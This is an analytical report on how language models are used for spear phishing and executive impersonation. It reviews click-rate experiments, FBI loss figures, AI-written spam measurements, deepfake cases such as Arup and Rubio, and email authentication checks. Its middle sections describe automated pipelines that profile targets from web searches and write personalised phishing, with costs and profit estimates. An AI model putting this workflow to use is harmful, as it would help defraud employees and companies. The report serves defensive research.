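
Field experiments on phishing come closer to the finance employee's situation than the tests with friends and colleagues do, because researchers send people a deceptive email and record how they respond. They usually measure the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link. Personalised emails written by language models drew more clicks than generic ones in these trials, though by less than the best-known figures suggest. Nobody yet knows how much imitating a colleague's style would add, because the researchers varied facts about the recipient but not the sender's style.

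### Emails built from a web search

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent one email to each of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They started with only the email addresses, as an outside attacker might. A program searched the web for each address and downloaded the first five results. One language model picked out the passages about the person, and a second condensed them into a profile. A third chose the most suitable sender from a list of 12 invented people, and a fine-tuned version of that model wrote the email. A typical email invited the recipient to a conference or proposed a collaboration, and included a link.

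The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the attacker would not need an account with an AI company. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost less than $0.03.

The search found public information about 4,010 employees. Of these, 3,310 received AI spear phishing and 600 received generic mail. A senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote to the other 100 by hand, after reading about each person for five minutes, and took two minutes to write each email. The 3,731 employees the search found nothing about received generic mail. Half of the generic emails were a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier security training, and half were a GPT-4o-written invitation to a staff survey.

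Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the AI spear phishing, compared with 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. The hand-written messages had the highest click rate, at 24.2% (24 clicks from 99 delivered emails).

Two features of the trial could have affected these rates. A week before the first email, the university told its staff that phishing training was coming, sent them material on spotting phishing and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite another experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them, so an unannounced attack would probably have succeeded more often. The university also whitelisted the sending server so that its spam filter would not block the emails. This probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in the researchers' test.

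### Closer to double than triple

According to Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, but this compares two different groups of people. Everyone who received AI spear phishing had some public profile, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without one.

People without a profile clicked on the same generic emails less often than people with one. Emails to them also bounced more often (17% against 9%), which suggests that more of the mailboxes that did accept mail were unused. Their lower click rate may therefore partly reflect unread emails rather than resistance to phishing.

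The published percentages also have different denominators. The 10.0% click rate for AI spear phishing is 330 clicks out of 3,310 emails sent, while the generic rates count only delivered emails. Using delivered emails for both raises the AI rate to 10.4%.

The 600 people with profiles who received generic mail are a fairer comparison group because the researchers chose them at random. The table uses delivered emails throughout and combines the two generic messages.

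| Public profile | AI spear phishing | Generic mail |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| All with a profile | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) |
| None | – | 3.6% (112 of 3,106) |

Among similar people, personalised emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. Because the generic groups are small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5. Personalised emails drew 1.5 times as many clicks as the generic AI email and 2.1 times as many as the password reset email.

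Czybik and colleagues also give a more exact figure of 2.74. It matches the rate for all spear phishing divided by the rate for all generic mail, so it seems to include the very successful hand-written messages. Without them the ratio is 2.6, before any correction for which recipients got which messages.

Even the fairer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the personalised emails offered conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones asked staff to reset a password or answer a survey. The password reset email also resembled messages from earlier training, so staff may have learned to recognise it.

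The strangest result in the table is that personalisation barely helped with people who had long profiles, about whom the attacker knew most. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, so the emails drifted from the person's work. But the drift they measured was slight. A typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. People with long profiles may also receive more invitations from strangers and ignore most of them.

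The hand-written messages suggest how much room for improvement the AI had. With only 99 emails, their true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above 10.4%. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the researchers' local models, and current models are far stronger than the ones they used.

### Twenty-five people in a group

The most widely repeated click rate for AI phishing, 54%, comes from a 101-person experiment that Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Their program used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each participant and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. It built an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases and found the wrong person in 4%.

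The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three of 26 people (12%) clicked on a control email adapted from ordinary spam, while 14 of 26 (54%) clicked on a fully automated email. When a person checked and sometimes corrected the AI's work, 14 of 25 (56%) clicked. Thirteen of 24 (54%) clicked on an email written by human experts.

With groups this small, the AI's true click rate could be from about 35% to 71%, and the control spam email's from 4% to 29%. These ranges don't overlap, so the personalised emails very probably drew more clicks than the spam. The claim that AI performed on par with human experts is much weaker, because the data are also compatible with the AI's click rate being more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts'.

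The expert email was a modest benchmark. The whole group got the same message, about a research project broad enough to interest students of any subject. A formatting mistake also turned the last lines of 11 of the 24 expert emails into one large link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. That difference could be due to chance, but without the mistake the experts' click rate might have been closer to 40%.

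The way participants were recruited probably raised all the rates. They signed up through flyers and university mailing lists for a $5 gift card, and the researchers told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". They also gave their university and field of study, which the program used to find them online. A student who has just told researchers about their research interests and then receives an email about a research opportunity in that field has good reason to open the link. The finance employee has no similar reason to expect a request about bank details.

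In other respects the test was harder for the attacker than the Braunschweig test. Nobody whitelisted the emails, which came from newly bought domains and had to get past commercial spam filters. The filters blocked none of the AI's emails, but they did block some candidate control messages, which the researchers had to drop.

An earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), tested 112 people and gives some idea of the trend. GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while emails people wrote using a set of psychological rules drew 69% to 79%. AI emails matched the human-written ones in the later experiment, but partly because the human-written ones did worse.

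Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues measured exactly these rates in two groups of 26 people. If the report took its figures from that experiment, they describe university volunteers, not victims of criminal campaigns.

### What an attack costs and earns

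The evidence on cost and time is firmer than the evidence on click rates. Heiding and colleagues spent about four cents per email on the AI, while researching and writing one by hand took them 34 minutes. In Braunschweig, the AI's emails cost about 29 cents per click. The hand-written ones took an expert seven minutes each, or about 29 minutes per click.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would earn:

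expected profit per email = payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to money. No good data exist for phishing, so the researchers used rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. They took an average payoff of $136 from industry estimates. At a 54% click rate, an attacker earns about $1.63 per email after costs and recovers the $16,120 spent building the program after roughly 9,900 emails. At the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, by the same formula, the attacker earns 23 cents per email and breaks even after about 70,000 emails.

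Automated phishing can therefore be profitable at either rate, but the scale it needs depends heavily on which experiment's rate is accurate. The calculation is also based on small consumer fraud, whereas a single false request that diverts a $20,000 supplier payment would cover the whole development cost.

### A message from the supervisor

The senders in both experiments were strangers to the recipients. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation, as they would after an account takeover. They worked with the security team of a large public university, which sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 staff and student workers.

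The emails used three scenarios. The first was an urgent request from the recipient's supervisor for information about professional development, the second was an invitation from an official university address to reserve solar eclipse glasses, and the third was a job offer from an unknown employee. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote a version from the same instructions. The researchers then adjusted the human versions to match GPT-4's in subject, urgency and personal detail, while keeping each writer's style.

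| Email | Clicked: human version | Clicked: GPT-4 version | Entered data: human version | Entered data: GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 did reliably better only with the eclipse email. For the supervisor's request, about 1,500 people received each version, enough to rule out a difference in clicks of more than about three percentage points. The apparent sender and the subject mattered far more than the actual author, since the supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer.

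This is the closest any of the trials comes to a test of style. However, the instructions were to write a "generic email from a supervisor", and neither writer tried to sound like the actual supervisors. The professional's prose and GPT-4's worked equally well under a supervisor's name. People who knew the supervisor may have found both slightly wrong, or hardly anyone may have noticed.

The recipients mostly attributed their response to the sender's address. The researchers sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the influence of the internal address at 4.77 on average, compared with 3.43 for urgency. Many had checked the address and the wording before going ahead, and some had looked for typing errors. A few had talked to their supervisor about professional development that same day, which is a likely coincidence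 when an attacker writes to thousands of people about an ordinary subject.

Finance staff did no better than their colleagues. Across the three emails, 26 of 202 clicked and 11 entered data, close to the university's overall rates of 11.5% and 5.1%.

Rates also vary between organisations. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written phishing and QR-code phishing on employees of three organisations. Czybik and colleagues report that the study had 36,699 recipients and that click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. The emails used public information about the organisation and were not tailored to individual employees, so an attacker can reach such rates without profiling anyone.

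### Adding a coworker's name

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used an open survey because a field experiment that named people's real coworkers could harm working relationships. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and told them that the emails were simulated phishing. Each participant supplied some facts about their job, which GPT-4o used to write eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants then chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

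Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the message named only their workplace. The rate was 36.4% when the message added their name and job title, 36.3% when it also added their responsibilities, and 43.0% when it also added a coworker's first name and a shared project. Only the 43.0% rate differed clearly from the 31.9% rate.

These percentages come from a survey about phishing that asked people what they would do, so they don't predict behaviour at work. Comparing the four levels is more useful, because the same people judged them all under the same conditions.

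GPT-4o never posed as the coworker, although its instructions didn't forbid it. It usually invented another person who mentioned the coworker in passing, and participants said they would open the link in 47% of those 300 emails. For the other 58 emails at the highest level of detail, the figure works out to about 21%. The model chose when to use this approach, so other differences between the emails may explain part of the gap. Francia and colleagues recommend that future experiments control the sender's identity directly.

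Participants also explained what made emails convincing or suspicious. Tone, clarity, formality or formatting came up in 46.4% of their explanations, as often as personal details did. One person trusted an email because its casual tone was typical of the office, while another took "I hope this finds you well" as a sign of a scam. People do judge work emails by their style, but these participants compared it with how people at their workplace generally write. They couldn't compare it with a known colleague's style because no email claimed to come from someone they knew at work.

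Comments about the channel were negative more often than comments about any other feature, at 58 of 62. Some people said a real request of that kind would have come through Microsoft Teams or by phone. When people didn't trust an email, they were less likely to report it and more likely to delete it if it contained more personal detail, which would leave a security team with fewer warnings.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, drew facts from another source, the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They found that 10 to 15 posts gave an attacker most of the useful information. Five language models wrote 17,916 emails based on the posts, but the researchers sent none of them. 70 people recruited online rated a small sample of these emails or of real phishing emails. On a five-point scale of suspiciousness, the AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and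 the real phishing emails averaged 4.44.

The difference in suspicion between real and AI-written phishing is probably overstated. The real phishing came from a database of reported emails, so someone had already recognised each one as fraudulent. The raters also weren't the people whose posts the models had used, so they couldn't tell whether the details were right. They rated genuine business emails from Enron as more suspicious (3.11) than the AI's phishing, which shows how hard it is to judge mail meant for someone else.

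In this study, the models matched their tone and vocabulary to the recipient's own posts, on the theory that people find their own way of writing persuasive. A request sent to a finance employee would therefore sound like that employee rather than the director.

### Why the click rates differ so much

Fully AI-written emails drew clicks from under 4% of recipients in one trial and 54% in another, and the quality of the writing explains only a little of that gap. The clearest evidence comes from Bethany and colleagues, who used one model to write emails to one workforce and got clicks from 4.8% of recipients in one case and 21.3% in another. People are more likely to click a link if the subject concerns them and they know the supposed sender.

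Recipients' expectations also matter. Heiding and colleagues' participants were expecting emails related to a study they had joined. The staff in Braunschweig were expecting a phishing test and had seen similar ones in 2024, when 5% to 7% of them clicked.

Click rates can change considerably depending on which recipients researchers count. Bethany and colleagues divided clicks by the number of people who received an email, including the half who never opened it. Among those who opened the supervisor's request, 35% clicked.

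Most of the evidence also comes from universities. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) notes that studies of simulated phishing mainly examine a single organisation, and that some are biased towards academic institutions. Its data cover 68,743 simulated phishing emails in 36 organisations over 45 months. A company can't use a rate from one campus to predict how its own staff will respond, so the comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the rates.

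### What a click leaves out

Many people who click a phishing link don't enter any data. In Bethany and colleagues' trial, half of those who opened the link in the supervisor's request entered data, but fewer than a quarter did so after the job offer. A high click rate may therefore overstate how many passwords an email captures. Even a captured password may not be enough to take over an account, depending on how the organisation protects its logins.

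Some people click on a link without trusting the email. The instructions in Braunschweig asked staff not to open links even if they suspected that an email was part of the exercise, presumably because some people click to see what happens. A person who didn't click may have been on holiday, so the lack of a click doesn't show how well they would have judged the message.

To comply with the bank-details request, the employee has to change a supplier's record rather than click a link. That takes longer, is part of the employee's job and may need someone else's approval. Opening a conference invitation takes almost no effort, so people who do it readily may still be careful with payments. None of these trials measured how many people would redirect money.

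### One click among many recipients

Low click rates give an organisation less protection than they seem to, because an attacker may need only one person to respond. If each of n recipients clicks with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one click) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a click rate of 10%, an attacker who emails 50 people has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of getting at least one click. The 50 emails cost about $1.50 in total.

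| Click rate | 5 recipients | 50 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (generic mail to all staff) | 18% | 87% |
| 6% (generic mail to people with profiles) | 27% | 95% |
| 10% (AI spear phishing) | 41% | 99.5% |
| 24% (hand-written spear phishing) | 75% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can email a whole workforce has little need for personalisation, since someone will probably click on even a generic email. Personalisation helps more when there are few worthwhile targets. In a finance team of five, increasing each person's click rate from 6% to 10% raises the chance that at least one person clicks from about one in four to two in five. Emails as good as the hand-written ones would raise it to three in four.

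In practice, recipients don't act independently. One may report the email, and the security team may then delete it from everyone else's inbox. If that happens after ten people have read it, then with a 10% click rate, the chance that at least one person clicks is 65% instead of 99.5%. Nearly identical emails are easier to stop this way than individually written ones.

The same formula applies to the more serious outcome of entering data. At Bethany and colleagues' overall rate of 5.1%, an attacker who writes to 50 people has a 93% chance that at least one will enter data. If this gives the attacker a working account, the mailbox will also contain messages that other people wrote to its owner. The attacker could therefore use a correspondent's mailbox to produce a good imitation of a company's director, even if the director never clicks on anything.

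### The missing test of style

None of these trials compared a message in the supposed sender's own style with the same message in another style. Chen and colleagues list 56 studies of AI-written phishing, and none of their short labels for each study's focus mentions imitating a known sender's style. The experiments with friends and colleagues show that people often fail to notice an imitation, and the phishing trials show that people act on messages from a supposed supervisor. These results don't establish whether more people would act if the message also sounded like the supervisor.

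Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an older experiment in which using people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. This suggests that a familiar connection can make phishing much more effective, but it doesn't separate the effect of a familiar name from that of a familiar style.

A direct test of the effect of style would be fairly simple to design. Staff would receive a short request under their own manager's name, with the same address, facts and link in every version. A model would write the request in neutral office prose for one group and imitate the manager's past emails for another. Any reliable difference in responses would come from style.

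The test would also be feasible. If 21% of people clicked on the neutral version, as they did on the supervisor's request, about 300 people per group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 31%. Detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,700 per group, only slightly more than Bethany and colleagues had.

Permission would be harder to get, because managers would have to hand over private mail and let researchers impersonate them to deceive their staff. Researchers would also need to record how often each recipient normally reads the manager's messages, since frequent contact in writing helped people recognise imitations in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

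A third group should receive a version that plainly doesn't sound like the manager, since a company that relies on style needs to know how many people the wrong style would stop from clicking. Bethany and colleagues' result is not encouraging, because about one person in five opened the link in an email presented as a supervisor's, even though nobody had written it to sound like that supervisor.

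## Recorded attacks and what they show about imitated style

Experiments show that an imitation can work, but not whether criminals imitate colleagues' writing or earn more money by doing so. Evidence on those questions comes from crime statistics, measurements of real malicious email and accounts of individual attacks. Fraud in a colleague's or supplier's name costs companies billions, and criminals use language models to write some of it, but hardly anyone has recorded whether the messages sounded like their supposed senders.

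### Losses reported to the FBI

The most detailed public figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The averages in the last column are the losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Year | Complaints of business email compromise | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
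| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses from business email compromise grew by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, less than inflation, and the average loss fell. Over the same two years, reported losses from all online crime grew by 67%, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion, so business email compromise fell from 24% of the total to 15%. Language models became cheap and good at writing email during this period, so a large effect on this kind of fraud should be visible, unless companies and banks also became better at stopping fraudulent payments.

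The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Only 135 were about business email compromise, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of all losses from that fraud. The average loss in those 135 cases was $224,000, nearly twice the average for other business email compromise complaints. A few very large thefts could explain the difference, and a company that has lost a lot of money is also more likely to investigate how the thief did it.

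The breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves out nearly 9,000 of the AI complaints and about $95 million in losses. Even if all the omitted losses came from business email compromise, AI would feature in only about 4% of the losses from that crime.

A bigger problem is that the FBI applies the label whenever a complaint mentions AI. An investment fraud that advertises an AI trading program could therefore count even if a person wrote every message, and investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI losses. A forged payment request written by a chatbot counts only if somebody at the victim's company suspects that a chatbot wrote it and says so. The finance employee who changed the packaging supplier's bank details would know that the money had gone to a thief, but probably not how the thief wrote the email.

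The FBI notes that complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and similarly concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because it would be just as wide if most of these criminals didn't use AI.

Many victims also never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, over seven times the reported losses, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That equals the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor of 7.1, so the figure adds no separate evidence about AI and seems to rest on the assumption that victims report AI fraud as often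 as other fraud.

### How much malicious email language models write

Researchers can examine the emails themselves instead of relying on victims' guesses. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of emails it had detected as spam or malicious between February 2022 and April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the method and results.

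Nobody can know for certain whether a model wrote a particular email. The researchers therefore assumed that people wrote nearly all email before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They counted any earlier email that a detector classed as machine-written as a mistake, which let them estimate how often the detector mistook human writing for machine writing. They calibrated three detectors this way, also tested them on emails they had generated themselves, and based their estimates on the most precise one.

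By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages. Both shares had risen steadily since ChatGPT's release, but the share for business email compromise had risen much more slowly. One likely reason is that spammers need huge numbers of slightly different messages, whereas someone asking a finance director for a wire transfer needs only one convincing email.

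The AI-written messages were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but they were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same email, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, concluded that attackers mostly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategy (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

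That extra formality is some evidence against widespread style imitation. Bosses often send their staff short, casual and slightly careless messages, like the director's "Ta, J." A criminal imitating that style would write less formal emails. These emails look as if someone asked a chatbot for a professional business message.

The method could easily have missed good imitations, though. Detectors flagged hardly any of the text from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models, and Barracuda might not have caught a convincing forgery sent from a hijacked account. Detection also doesn't show whether the attacker gave the model samples of anyone's writing. The 14% is therefore a conservative estimate of how much of this fraud AI wrote, and it doesn't measure how much of the fraud imitated a particular person.

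It is also about 26 times the 0.5% of business email compromise complaints that mention AI. The two figures measure different things, since Barracuda's emails were attempts and the FBI's complaints come mostly from people who noticed a fraud. AI-written attempts might also succeed less often than others. But one would expect a gap this large if victims seldom know how a message was written.

*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, thought AI-written spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained text. His view is reasonable for mass mailings, which filters can recognise by other signs, but less reassuring for a two-line request from a colleague's real account, which is also only text. The study's measurements also end in April 2025, and both the models and the people using them have had more than a year and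 a half to improve since.

### The messages from "Marco Rubio"

In mid-June 2025, an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, according to a senior official and a State Department cable cited by Hudson and Natanson in *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*.

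This attacker used Signal, an unmanaged channel. The account's display name, "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", looks like an official email address but isn't Rubio's real one. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the targets and sent at least one a text inviting them to talk on Signal. According to the cable, the impostor was probably trying to get access to information or accounts.

There is little evidence about the writing. Officials declined to disclose what the messages said, so nobody outside the investigation can compare them with anything Rubio wrote. The passages of the cable quoted in CBS News's *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* mention AI-generated text and voice messages but not writing style. The only text they describe is the invitation to use Signal, which leaves little room for personal habits. The foreign ministers may also have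 had few private messages from Rubio to compare it with. In this case, "writing style" could mean little more than sounding like a senior American official.

The case doesn't show that the imitation worked either. Lee (2025) reports in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that one official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Hudson and Natanson found it unclear whether any targets had replied.

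The voice was probably the more persuasive part, and it was easy to make. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hudson and Natanson that 15 to 20 seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice. He added that voicemail suits impostors because it isn't interactive. Recipients can't ask questions, the method participants used to expose imitations in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

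### Other people in government

A month earlier, senators, governors and business executives had received calls and texts from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from Wiles's personal phone, and some people heard a voice like hers, which AI may have generated. Lee reports that the calls and messages did not come from Wiles's number, so this was another attack through an unmanaged channel and not an account takeover, although Hudson and Natanson describe it as a breach of the phone. The impostor could use the contacts to choose whom to approach, but public reports don't establish whether the impostor also had any of Wiles's messages to copy.

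Both cases resemble the impersonations of senior officials that the FBI warned about in 2025 and traces back to 2023. Some impostors offered a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. They then asked for a copy of a passport, a transfer of money abroad or an introduction to someone the target knew. Others asked for an authentication code that would copy the target's contact list to the impostor's device, which gave the impostor new people to target.

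The FBI describes the voice messages in this campaign as AI-generated, but it doesn't describe the texts that way or mention any official's writing style. Most of the requests would work without imitating that style. For example, someone who hopes to join a company's board will probably pay more attention to the offer than to how it is written.

An attacker can also invent the sender, so that there is no real person's style to imitate. In a campaign that began in April 2025, someone posing as a fictitious State Department official invited researchers, activists, journalists and former officials to a meeting. The aim was to get them to connect an outside application to their Gmail accounts, which would have given the attacker lasting access to their mail. CBS News reports that security companies attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

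### Arup and the video call

The best-known corporate case depended on faked faces and voices. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message in the name of the chief financial officer about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing until a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million).

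Arup said its internal systems had not been compromised. The attacker therefore had no more access than a lookalike sender, but added a fake video call. They didn't need a hijacked account, which would have made the first message more believable.

The written message made the employee suspicious, and the call then overcame the suspicion, so the writing did not persuade the employee by itself. The message may not have sounded like the chief financial officer, or any request for a secret transaction may have seemed odd.

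A single theft can also distort the statistics. The $25 million stolen in this case is nearly as much as the total losses reported in 2025 in the 135 American complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI. One more theft of that size would almost double the annual total, but it would not show that such attacks had become more common.

### Thefts that needed no imitation

The FBI describes three thefts from 2025 and doesn't mention AI in any of them. In March, a person in Missouri about to complete a property purchase received an email that seemed to come from the title company, the firm handling the transfer, with details for wiring more than $1.3 million to a thief's account. In April, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. In August, homebuyers sent more than $449,000 after receiving an email in their lawyers' name.

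People buy homes so rarely that they can't know how a clerk at the title company writes. The thief needs to know that a purchase is about to close, who is handling it and roughly how much is due, all of which may be in a hijacked mailbox. The thief then sends the payment request when the buyer expects one. The packaging supplier's invoice works the same way, although the finance employee has some of the director's old emails to compare the request with.

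In the Oregon case, the receiving bank already knew about the account from the Missouri theft and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the wire. The wording of the original email did not affect the recall.

### Surveys and security companies' figures

Surveys produce much higher numbers than the crime statistics. The research company Gartner found that 41% of security chiefs had seen an attempt at deception involving an employee phone call in the past year, and 36% had seen one in a video call, according to Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*. (A CISO is a chief information security officer.)

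These figures are the shares of organisations that noticed at least one attempt. An organisation with 50,000 staff that received one strange phone call counts the same as a small firm that receives such calls every week, and neither needs to have lost any money. The security chief also has to decide, usually without a recording, whether a caller used a cloned voice or was just a good mimic.

Respondents to the same survey seem to have interpreted its questions differently. Only 79% reported an incident of email phishing, spear phishing or business email compromise in twelve months. Practically every organisation with email receives phishing, so the remaining respondents must have either counted only attacks that did some damage or been unaware of the others. The answers about calls may be just as inconsistent.

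Security companies' data cover far more messages, but only those their products scan and classify. Barracuda analysed more than 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and reported that 34% of companies experience at least one account takeover every month, according to Digital Terminal's *AI and Phishing as a Service Fuel Rise in Email Attacks*. If every company faced an independent 34% risk each month, more than 99% would have a takeover within a year. More likely, the same companies are affected repeatedly, perhaps because they have more accounts. The figure also doesn't measure how many intruders then wrote to a colleague, or how many of those imitated the account owner's style.

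Proofpoint, which sells email protection, lists "matched writing style" among the things attackers gain from AI, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). The article gives no data on how often this happens.

The main example in that article is a different kind of attack, in which one attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company, using a different account and asking about a different property each time. Every exchange ended with the attacker asking the agent to join a video meeting. In one, the meeting invitation came 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m. The agents had never heard of these senders, so they had no familiar style to recognise. The attack shows how easily AI can produce messages from 30 plausible strangers, which is a problem for filters that look for repeated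 text.

Barracuda and Proofpoint both sell protection against the attacks they count, so they have a reason to choose alarming examples, though their numbers may still be accurate. The study of AI-written email also used Barracuda's data, but it had a baseline from before ChatGPT and a stated method that other researchers can criticise.

### What a model's developer can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on how people misuse their models. These reports are the most direct source of evidence of style imitation, because the companies can see activity that victims and mail filters can't. If an attacker pastes thirty of the director's emails into a chatbot and asks for another one about bank details, the developer may have a record of both the samples and the request.

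But the developer may not be able to tell that a request is part of a crime. Assistants and speechwriters also ask for text in their employer's style, and the developer usually can't see whether anyone sent the email, who received it or whether money moved. Threat reports describe misuse that the company noticed, often in accounts it then banned, so they can show that a technique exists but not how common it is. An attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a private computer, as Shi and colleagues did for under $5, will not appear in them.

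### Has imitated style raised losses?

There is good evidence that criminals use language models to write fraudulent business email, and officials have reported one prominent attempt to copy a known person's writing. There is very little evidence that style imitation has raised losses. Neither the FBI nor Barracuda compared the style of fraudulent messages with that of the person impersonated, and there is no public evidence of any loss in the Rubio case.

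Losses that involve AI-written email include money that criminals would have stolen without AI. If AI wrote 14% of successful business email compromise messages in 2025, and these earned as much as the others, about $430 million would have gone to people who used AI. Without it, many of them would have written the emails themselves, as criminals did before 2022, and stolen much of the same money. AI would have added only the rest of the loss, and only some of that would be due to sounding like a particular colleague.

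The flat trend in losses also makes a very large effect unlikely so far. If imitated style had raised losses in 2025 by a quarter above what they would otherwise have been, losses from the rest of business email compromise would have had to fall by about a sixth since 2023. Better defences could have caused such a fall, but complaints rose by 15% over the same period. An effect of a few per cent would not show in these figures.

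Researchers could use security companies' records to measure more directly whether forged emails have become closer in style to those of the impersonated executives. These companies hold fraudulent emails from before and after ChatGPT's release, and those that filter a company's mail may also have the executives' real emails. A single forged request is too short for a reliable comparison, but an average over thousands could show a change. To learn whether closer imitation increases losses, the researchers would also need to know which requests led to a payment.

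## Technical checks on accounts, devices and messages

A company can check much about a message without looking at how it is written. Mail servers can check which domain it came from, sign-in systems can check who opens an account, and monitoring software can detect unusual account activity. A better imitation of a colleague's style doesn't help an attacker get past these checks, but each has gaps that attackers already use.

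### One email through SPF, DKIM and DMARC

The domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign. Suppose the company's domain is fabrikam.com and an outside accounting firm pays the company's bills. The director's request about bank details must then go from the company's mail server to the firm's.

An email carries two sender addresses. The reader sees the one on the "From" line. Servers use the other, called the envelope address, much as a post office uses the return address on an envelope. The original design of email does not stop a sender from falsifying both.

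Before sending the message, the company's server adds a digital signature under a system called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). It computes the signature from the text, the "From" line and some other headers, using a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the company publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domains.

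The firm's server then makes three checks, which Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe in more detail:

1. **Sender Policy Framework (SPF).** The server looks up the envelope domain in DNS, finds the list of machines that may send mail for it, and checks that the machine now connecting is on the list.
2. **DKIM.** The server fetches the public key of the domain named in the signature and checks that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message.
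3. **Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC).** The server checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain on the "From" line. One match is enough.

The third check, DMARC, is necessary because SPF looks only at the domain on the envelope. A thief can send a message from their own domain, put that domain on the envelope, and write the director's address on the "From" line. The message passes SPF but fails DMARC, because the thief's domain doesn't match fabrikam.com, the domain in the director's address.

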